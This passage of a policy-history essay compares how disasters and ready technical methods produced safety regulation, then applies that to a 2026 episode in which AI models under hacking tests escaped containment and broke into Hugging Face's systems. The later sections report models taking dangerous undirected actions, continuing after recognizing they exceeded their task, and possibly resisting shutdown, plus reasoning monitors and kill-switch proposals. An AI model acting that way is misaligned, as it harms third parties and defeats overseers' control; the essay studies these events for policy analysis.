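| ADS-B Out on civil aircraft in most controlled airspace | Required since January 2020 |
| ADS-B In on civil aircraft | Agreed in principle, not law |
| ADS-B In and Out on military aircraft | Under negotiation |
| ACAS X | Recommended by the NTSB, not required |

Cruz said in November that he expected Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. If it does not, both bills will expire and the new Congress will have to start again in January.

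## Whether the event or the ready method made the difference

Sixteen months after the Cerritos collision, airlines were legally required to install a device that was not yet in full production. Congress was still negotiating over a different device twenty-two months after the Potomac collision, even though American Airlines already had it in more than 300 planes. Both collisions were shocking and both devices were nearly ready, so something else must explain part of the difference.

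The table compares the main cases and adds the American drug poisonings of 1937. Times are counted from when most of the public learned of the event. The time to an enforceable test ends when the text of a technical rule became final, though companies often had years to comply.

| Event | Method | Earlier development | Time to statute or decision | Time to enforceable test | Would it have prevented the event? |
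|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Proof of safety before sale | Animal toxicity tests already existed | 8 months | The law named no test | Almost certainly |
| Thalidomide, July 1962 | Controlled trials of efficacy | 14 years since the streptomycin trial | 3 months | Nearly 8 years | No |
| GM's investigation of Nader, March 1966 | Crash-protection standards | About 25 years since De Haven began his crash research | 6 months | 11 months | No, but it reduces road deaths |
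| Searle's faulty studies, January 1976 | GLP | 13 years since the first drug-factory rules | 10 months (draft rule) | About 3 years | It would have made the faults harder to hide |
| Cerritos, August 1986 | TCAS II | 30 years since the Grand Canyon collision | 16 months | 2 years 4 months | Possibly |
| TWA Flight 800, July 1996 | Nitrogen inerting | About 25 years since the FAA's DC-9 flights | 12 years | 12 years | Very probably |
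| Volkswagen, September 2015 | On-road emissions tests | 8 years since the first European tests on cars | 40 days | 40 days | Probably |
| Potomac, January 2025 | ADS-B In | 17 years since the NTSB first urged it | None after 22 months | None | Possibly |

How long a method had been in development depends on where one starts counting. Engineers had worked on collision avoidance for thirty years by 1986, but the FAA had chosen the TCAS design only five years before. A long history did not bring quick adoption. Inerting was almost as old as collision avoidance, yet it took twelve years to become a requirement.

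Whether somebody had already drafted the legal text is a better guide to speed. Bills were before Congress when the public learned of the elixir, thalidomide and GM's detectives, and European officials were already working on limits for emissions measured on the road when the Volkswagen scandal broke. Those four decisions took between 40 days and eight months, while the other four took ten months or more. Part of the reason is simply that writing a law takes time. A pending bill also means that somebody in power already cares about the problem, and its sponsors may look for an event to publicize, as Kefauver's staff did when they took Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*.

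### What the event changed

In Europe the Volkswagen scandal changed surprisingly little. The scandal probably prevented another postponement of the road limits, but governments still weakened them.

TCAS was also under development before the Cerritos collision, which made a voluntary product compulsory. Some federal car safety law was coming anyway, and the Nader scandal mostly made it stricter.

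The 1962 drug bill depended far more on its event, the thalidomide disaster, because it had been close to failing that spring. The disaster saved the bill's efficacy requirement, even though it gave no reason for having one. *New Rules for New Drugs* describes the result as a response that "far exceeded the nightmare case that provoked it".

### The poisonings of 1937

People often say that disasters produce safety laws, but few have checked how this happens. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, examine what they call the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public protests, and elected officials respond with a law. This narrative competes with capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*,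 quote Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the claim "remains virtually unexamined", and cite them for the point that observing a law after a crisis does not explain what caused the law.

Carpenter and Sin studied the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 using the papers of its Senate sponsor, Royal Copeland, and the records of the FDA and the American Medical Association. The Act is a good test because Congress had been considering the bill for more than four years when the disaster happened.

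In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance, then shipped it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) points out that a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but the law required neither. The FDA could seize the product only because it was labeled an "elixir," which implies alcohol, and contained no alcohol.

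Ballentine, writing in the FDA's own magazine, states that by 1937 most of the arguments over a new law had been resolved and that Congress had merely stalled. That is too tidy. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, gives a fuller account. He was a law professor who had helped draft the original bill in 1933, and he admits to being a biased judge. He thought there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass, because the industries feared that defeating it outright would cost them their customers' trust. They fought to make it weak, and three issues dominated:

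- whether the FDA could seize a mislabeled product in many places at once;
- whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission would police advertising;
- how easily courts could overturn regulations, such as limits on insecticide left on fruit.

The Senate had passed a compromise on seizures in March 1937, but Congress settled the other two issues only after the deaths. The FDA lost control of advertising in March 1938. In June the apple growers, who used sprays containing lead and arsenic, won a new way to challenge regulations in court, though a milder one than the House had passed. The poisonings do not seem to have helped the FDA much on either issue.

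The poisonings led Congress to add premarket review of new drugs to the bill. The drafters of 1933 had kept the existing system, in which the FDA acted after a violation. Cavers thought that licensing would protect consumers better but that Congress would not have accepted it. Soon after the poisonings, Copeland introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government had found them "not unsafe". The Senate passed it without debate, and a fuller House version became part of the Act. Cavers thinks the disaster could well have happened under any of the earlier bills, although they would have given the FDA better grounds for seizing the drug.

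Carpenter told WNYC Studios in *The Life and Times of the FDA* that the sulfanilamide tragedy did more than anything else to bring about the requirement for approval before sale. Cavers's history supports him on that section of the Act, but not the broader claim that the deaths produced the Act as a whole.

FDA officials also used the deaths to argue for licensing. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace sent Congress a report that presented the tragedy as avoidable and included a letter and a photograph. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter, claims that attitudes changed when Wallace distributed photographs of a white six-year-old girl who had died.

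An earlier poisoning shows that the number of victims did not decide whether policy changed. In 1930 a contaminated patent medicine, Jamaica ginger, paralyzed tens of thousands of Americans, many of whom drank it for its alcohol during Prohibition, but no change in policy followed. Wilcox (2008), in *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, asks why there was so little outrage. Many people blamed the victims. Congress also had no bill like Copeland's waiting, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of little sympathy from the effect of having no bill ready.

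*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the legislators behind the 1938 law hastily adopted animal tests that nobody had validated as a guide to human reactions. That criticism is overstated, because the Act did not name particular tests, and animal tests would have caught the poison that prompted it. They were much less useful for thalidomide, which does not cause birth defects in ordinary rats.

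### When officials learn from a disaster

A new law can follow a disaster without anybody having learned much. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorts official responses into five patterns:

1. a sudden change with little or no investigation;
2. an incomplete investigation that states the obvious or protects officials;
3. a change that has little to do with what the investigators recommended;
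4. a thorough investigation that changes nothing;
5. a thorough investigation that leads to a suitable change.

Birkland counts only the last as real learning. His example is the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely. GLP fits this pattern well because FDA inspectors found specific faults and the agency wrote rules against them. The 1962 efficacy requirement does not fit the pattern. Investigators examined the Potomac collision thoroughly, but it has so far led to no law on cockpit equipment.

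Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes is the best evidence in his work that preparation matters. In a 2005 lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, he linked a series of earthquakes to policy changes, such as California's rules on school buildings after the 1933 earthquake and on hospitals after the 1971 earthquake. He found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much. Congress created a national earthquake program in 1977 but did not create an equivalent for wind until 2004. Birkland gives much of the credit to a large community of seismologists and engineers who kept pressing for a program between disasters.

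Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* includes a count of *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002 that fits this explanation. Of the 345 stories about earthquakes, 210 were not about a particular event, compared with only 13 of the 376 stories about hurricanes.

Earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways too. People can evacuate before a hurricane, which makes it less frightening. Earthquake protection relies mainly on engineering, while hurricane protection often requires unpopular limits on where people can build. Engineers with an acceptable remedy will look more influential than planners with an unpopular one, even if both prepared equally well.

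Laws that contain a sensible lesson may still have little effect. Congress set up a program in 1988 to reduce damage from future disasters. By mid-1996, the government had spent less than 2 per cent as much on it as on general disaster relief.

### Responses that need no new method

Balleisen and colleagues compare oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They start from cases that usually led to some change in regulation and ask how the change came about. They conclude that different crises can lead to different kinds of response, and that a crisis doesn't always lead to regulation. Mass shootings in the United States may be an example of crises that produced no significant regulatory change.

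The summary of *Policy Shock* lists responses to crises that range from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to stronger incentives, more disclosure, reorganized agencies and tighter standards. Some of these need no technical method. A government under pressure can reorganize an agency, for example, without waiting for engineers to finish a test. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the United States broke up the agency that had both issued offshore drilling leases and policed the drilling. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011.

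Reorganizing agencies after a disaster may be useful, but it is also an easy way to appear active. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland argues that the September 11 attacks gave no good reason to reorganize emergency management, since the response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well. Congress still moved the federal disaster agency into the new Department of Homeland Security. In Birkland's view, the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to deal with natural disasters.

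### What a ready method changed

The 1978 San Diego and 1986 Cerritos air collisions come closest to a controlled comparison. San Diego was deadlier, but the FAA did not yet have a device it could require, and by 1986 it did. Fuel-tank inerting likewise became a requirement only after a cheaper design was available. In both cases the government developed the method partly because of an earlier accident, so the event and the method were not independent causes. A disaster that seems to have had no effect on regulation may have prompted work on a method that regulators require after a later one.

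The 1972 ruling on crash-test dummies is an unusually precise example of a rule stopped by the lack of a tight enough test specification. The car safety agency published a tighter dummy specification within eight months, which removed the court's objection. But the airbag rule did not begin to take effect until the 1987 models, mainly because the agency had lost political support in the meantime.

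It is easier for legislators to pass a law without a ready method than for courts and inspectors to enforce it. Congress passed the 1938 Act without naming a test, and in 1962 it required trials that few companies knew how to run. The FDA then took almost eight years to produce a definition it could enforce. The first car standards took less than a year, largely because the government's purchasing office had already written most of them. In these cases, having a ready method mattered more to how soon a law changed companies' behavior than to whether Congress passed it.

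### Trial statistics without a disaster

In February 1998, regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, a guideline that no disaster had prompted. It is usually known as ICH E9, after the International Conference on Harmonisation, which produced it. Under the guideline, companies should choose their main measure of success and plan the analysis before they see the results. They should also, as far as possible, analyze patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, even if some stopped taking the drug.

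Much of the pressure for common rules came from commercial convenience. A company that wanted to sell a drug in three markets did not want to meet three different sets of statistical requirements, and a regulator could review an application more easily if it followed familiar rules. By 1994 the authorities in all three regions had also published their own statistical guidance, so the negotiators had existing texts to reconcile.

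ICH E9 did not need a crisis of its own, but it relied on regulators who had gained power after earlier ones. The guidance is not legally binding, and a company may defend another approach. Ignoring it is risky, though, because the agencies that helped write it decide whether the drug goes on sale. In the United States, the regulator's power to judge efficacy came from the law passed after thalidomide. The guidance's care over excluded patients also owes something to earlier embarrassments, such as the Anturane trial, which left out nine deaths.

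Balleisen and colleagues give another example of regulation without a crisis, the Acid Rain Program that Congress created in 1990.

### Other explanations

An expert agency may matter more than either the event or the method. *Power to the People or to the Professionals?* (Melnick, 2011) reviews Carpenter's argument that the FDA became powerful by adopting the professional standards of clinical pharmacologists and building a network of like-minded people in universities and companies. This helps explain how the FDA could issue GLP without a new statute, and perhaps why the United States required proof of efficacy before Britain and West Germany did. But expertise does not ensure that an agency will regulate. The FAA knew a great deal about ADS-B In, yet twelve weeks before the Potomac collision it refused to require the technology even on small commercial flights.

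Most of the successful laws also had a stubborn sponsor. Copeland rewrote and reintroduced his bill for five years before Congress passed it. But stubbornness is just as common among people who fail. Senator Nelson pressed for a federal drug-testing agency for years and never got one, and the NTSB had been asking for ADS-B In since 2008. A proposal may have little chance without a determined sponsor, but having one is a weak predictor of success.

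Divisions among the interested parties can help or hurt a bill, depending on whether they split its opponents or its supporters. In 1934 Copeland gave up the power to set several quality grades for each food, and magazine publishers, who had feared for their advertising, largely dropped their opposition. Law and Libecap write in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* that, before the first federal food and drug law of 1906, competing interests could not form a coalition behind a bill until press exposés and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* helped bring one together. Supporters of ADS-B In had a similar difficulty in 2026, when they were split between two bills.

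Clear blame probably helps as well. The public could easily blame Massengill, GM and Volkswagen, while the TWA 800 investigators could not be certain what had ignited the fuel vapor. But Congress acted within sixteen months of the Cerritos collision, which the NTSB blamed mainly on the air traffic system.

### How much eight cases can show

Besides the event itself, at least six factors may have helped produce regulation: a drafted law, a ready method, an expert agency, a persistent sponsor, divided opponents and a clear culprit. Each can be present or absent, which gives 64 possible combinations, and the eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Several of the factors also tend to occur together. Nobody can work out from these cases how much each factor contributed, or how likely the next disaster is to produce a law.

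The choice of cases makes this worse, because seven of the eight ended in a requirement. Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their book. The division between decisions with and without a drafted text comes from these same eight cases, so it needs testing on others.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The Potomac collision shows that a disaster and a nearly ready device do not always bring a law within eighteen months. ICH E9 shows that an industry can adopt a method that had no disaster of its own, and the 1938 Act shows that Congress does not always wait for somebody to specify a test.

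Aviation would suit a larger study because the NTSB keeps its safety recommendations and the replies to them, including refusals. A researcher could take every fatal accident after which the NTSB recommended new equipment, use documents from before the accident to judge how ready the equipment was, and measure how often and how quickly the FAA required it. The sample would include accidents after which the FAA required nothing.

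## The 2026 break-ins by AI models under test and the official response

In the summer of 2026, AI models that companies were testing broke into other companies' computer systems. The European Union, California and the US government had already adopted rules or agreements for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. None of these measures followed an AI disaster with mass casualties. The break-ins led to bills in Congress and voluntary promises by six companies. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

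### Rules that came before the break-ins

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. A code of practice that companies may follow to show they comply with the Act came out in July 2025. California's SB 53, signed that September, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has also passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

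The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models under agreements with their developers. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from August 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) records that it signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see their capabilities. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Government testing before release was therefore already routine, but it depended on the companies' consent.

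### An order prompted by a demonstration

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). Plans for a presidential order on AI and cybersecurity followed.

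President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other partners, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found few other differences between the two texts.

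The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then choose whether to give the government early access. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

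The Mythos announcement loosely fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden, and officials treated the model as a danger although it had not hurt anyone. But no finished test existed, so the order directed agencies to write one. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction, but worried that its vague criteria would let the government use it against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

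Ten days later the government did use compulsion. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It had imposed them without a new statute, as the FDA had done with Good Laboratory Practice.

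### The disclosures

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed similar incidents with their own models.

Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own security alert to 19 July and its public admission to 21 July. The law professor Peter Salib said on a Lawfare podcast that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI's timeline contradicts that, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the attack first.

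The known damage was small. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but saw no sign that they had altered its public models. OpenAI still called the incident a "warning shot". The incident fits Birkland's definition better than thalidomide does, because the news was sudden and most officials seem to have learned of OpenAI's role at the same time as the public. Disclosures by other companies made it harder to dismiss the incident as a fluke. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases at Anthropic alone by the end of September.

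### A bill that was already written

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident, and a company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

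The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) was drafted before the Hugging Face breach became public, although press coverage linked the two. A copy from Lieu's office is dated 13 July at the foot of each page, three days before Hugging Face reported the attack. The sponsors already had a proposal, and the breach gave them a good moment to introduce it, much as the thalidomide story helped Kefauver's staff with a bill they had spent years on.

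This may explain why the bill fits the breach so poorly. It applies to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI's models were in a structured test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* (2026) concludes that the incident would probably not have triggered the government's powers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released.

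A lawyer could argue that the testing exception no longer applied. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and nobody was controlling the models once they were inside another company's systems. But OpenAI could also have relied on "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models, but leaves the details to later rules. Companies can probably do much of this for models on their own servers, since Anthropic withdrew two models from all its users in June. It is less clear how a company would prove that it can shut down a model that interferes with the attempt, which is one of the incidents the bill covers. The department would have 90 days to issue a binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so companies might have to comply three months before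 the government explained how.

The bill would also require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days, but only to the department, and it would exempt nonpublic information in those reports from public records laws. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before it expires with the session in January. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, so he will be well placed to reintroduce the bill if it expires.

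### An unpublished framework

A letter dated 30 July called for an independent investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, investigated how OpenAI's models had behaved and published a report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. The National Transportation Safety Board automatically investigates air accidents, but Congress has not decided who should investigate AI incidents or what counts as one.

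The testing framework Trump ordered in June was due on 1 August. On 4 August, officials showed it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Axios, officials did not let the companies photograph the document, so the companies had to rely on memory. Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

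Axios also learned that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by models they had not yet released. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had admitted to two weeks before the meeting, was one such incident. One of Axios's sources said the definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one. Companies had commented on an earlier draft of the framework, so there had been at least some opportunity for changes.

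Some secrecy is sensible. Volkswagen could cheat partly because the emissions test was predictable, and a developer that knew the questions in a hacking test could train a model to do well or badly on them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which models it will test, who will test them and what happens if the results are alarming. A company cannot plan for a threshold it does not know, which was also part of the manufacturers' complaint about the crash-test dummy in 1972.

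### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. It runs to two pages and calls for:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
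- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them;
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the other three.

The accord also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This clause was presumably a response to the break-ins. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty, and he said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

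The accord partly resembles Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). Its internal team corresponds to GLP's quality assurance unit, but the accord has no equivalent of GLP's required records and government inspections. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, who is not required to report to the government.

By 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a stricter measure. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that their bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Liability does not depend on a ready test, because it penalizes the harm and leaves companies to work out how to prevent it. It works best when victims can find out who attacked them, but Hugging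 Face did not know until OpenAI told it.

On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates. The list below follows the White House statement as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | Due |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
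| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic company standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are in an awkward order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company may write its own. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Still, the deadlines make the pledges easier to check, since by January outsiders can at least ask each company whom it has hired.

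### Three proposals in Congress

In early December, Congress also had three broader proposals before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began working on the FRONTIER Act before the break-ins. It grew out of a draft they published in June, which would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The version they introduced would have stopped states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it could have blocked some of the measures people demanded after the breach. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep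 stronger laws. According to Transformer, the revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders without being told to. The draft fits the July breach better than approval before release does, because OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

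### Requirements, proposals and pledges

| Measure | Kind | Drafted before the disclosures? | Method or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requirement | Yes | Reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Requirement | Yes | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary agreement | Yes | Tests before release, already in use |
| Executive order and August framework | Voluntary arrangement | Order yes, framework at least partly | Classified test, still to be developed in June |
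| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Yes | A capability, with standards to follow |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | Proposal | Unclear | Liability, which needs no set test |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Yes, in an earlier form | Evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Unclear | Evaluations and approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposal | Unclear | Evaluators inside companies, and liability |
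| White House accord and deadlines | Pledge | Apparently not | Goals, with each company choosing its methods |

All the legal requirements in the table are older than the break-ins. The June export controls were also compulsory, but they ended before anyone outside the companies knew of an intrusion. State laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face, according to Axios. Klonick (2026) argues more broadly in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that most existing and proposed AI rules do not apply to models that companies use only internally.

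It is too early to call this a failure to act. Only about four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's admission, and of the seven earlier events that ended in a requirement, only thalidomide and the Volkswagen scandal had produced a statute or final decision within that time. But whether a text had already been drafted is so far a poor guide to the response in this case. The kill switch bill was fully drafted before the event, and no committee had approved it by late November.

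### Whether hype is leading to the wrong rules

Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, thinks OpenAI's account of the breach steered legislators toward the wrong remedy. The company described models so capable and determined that they broke out of their test. She thinks this turned its apology into an advertisement while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products. A kill switch seems like the answer to people who accept those claims, because they will look for a way to stop an overpowerful machine.

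In her view, the breach revealed more ordinary failures by OpenAI, which had reduced its own safeguards, contained its test badly and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight and no duty to disclose the risk. She would require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that a poor choice of rules may last, as website cookie notices have.

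Others agreed with parts of this. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", according to Klonick. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that investors hear OpenAI's stories about danger as stories about power. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) also calls the breach a security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but adds that "the implications are real".

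The date of the kill switch bill weakens one part of Klonick's case. Its sponsors had a text by 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement cannot have given them the idea, though it may have brought them more attention. Her objection to the remedy is stronger, because the bill exempts testing, the setting in which the breach began.

Others regard the breach as a clear warning about the models themselves. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quote Nate Soares, director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called it a warning shot "to not make them smarter". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called it a wake-up call and expects more autonomous cyberattacks if development continues on its present course. The Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that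 his fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

OpenAI's August report partly supports both sides. It says an internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, which suggests poor management. It also describes models taking dangerous actions that nobody had directed, with some continuing after they recognized that they were probably exceeding their task. Better containment would limit the damage from such behavior but would not make models less inclined to behave that way. OpenAI says it is changing how it trains models as well as how it isolates them. Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" is therefore incomplete.

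The two sides disagree most about whether to slow or ban the development of more capable models, and less about the first steps. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wanted to prevent "absolute disaster", called for compulsory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, which Klonick also supports in some form. The accord's auditors and the Hawley-Murphy bill also partly cover her list. Public incident reporting, which needs less new science than a test for dangerous behavior, still does not exist at the federal level.

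OpenAI has adopted a more specific measure than any in the accord. Whenever it trains or evaluates its most capable models with tools, it now requires monitoring by software that reads the reasoning the models write out as they work and flags misbehavior. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them without anyone's approval. It already had the monitoring software before the breach but had not run it on the tests that led to the breach. The company says the version it was using in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. OpenAI had improved that version with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse.

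## Arguments over relying on an AI warning shot

OpenAI and others called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot, but people who use the term disagree about what effect such an incident can have. Some expect it to push governments into regulating AI. Others think it will have little effect unless campaigners have already prepared the public, that governments may act without a warning shot, or that a clear one will never come.

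### Waiting for a Chernobyl

The hopeful argument is that governments mostly regulate harms that have already happened, so they will do little about the gravest dangers of AI, which have not happened yet, until an incident makes those dangers concrete. It also assumes that governments will do something useful after the incident, and most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

According to Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of an AI company expects no effective intervention before "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive reportedly considers such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Russell gave a similar account to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, in which the executive's reason was that such a disaster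 "would get governments to regulate". The remark is second-hand and Russell does not name the executive, so it shows at most how one company head talks in private.

*Preparing for a warning shot* gives a more careful version of the argument. After an incident, people who worry about AI can ask officials to respond to a failure that everyone has seen instead of a forecast, and measures such as pauses or compulsory oversight become easier to discuss. The essay quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has said that "much more significant action" would depend on stronger evidence of imminent danger and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that might work. That evidence could come from an experiment as well as from an incident.

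The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives the hopeful view some support. It reached 100 million users in two months and made AI's abilities obvious to officials, although it was not a disaster. Legislators amended the draft EU AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. Yet the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park in England produced only non-binding declarations. Queally (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a critic of the race between AI companies, who thinks the attack on Hugging Face has made agreements to limit the pace of development "more viable" among American companies. The White House accord of late September dealt with controls and audits instead.

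### Events that need explaining

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a fantasy to rely on a warning shot to bring about regulation. They argue that people recognize a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would mean, so the more persuading campaigners do beforehand, the more an incident will help.

Suppose AI software that sets drug doses in several hospitals kills a few hundred patients while pursuing a goal nobody intended. Each hospital would investigate its own deaths. The first explanations might be a faulty update, a staff error or sabotage, and lawyers would have reasons to prefer some of these to others. If investigators traced the deaths to the AI a year later, many people would by then have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The public would never have had the single moment of discovery that Birkland's definition of a focusing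 event requires.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, adds a logical objection. A warning shot does little harm, or people would call it a disaster, so anyone who was not worried before can take it as proof that the danger was overblown, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. Gwern thinks that people who promise to worry once they see a warning shot are defining the term in a "viciously circular" way, because they will count only an event that convinces them.

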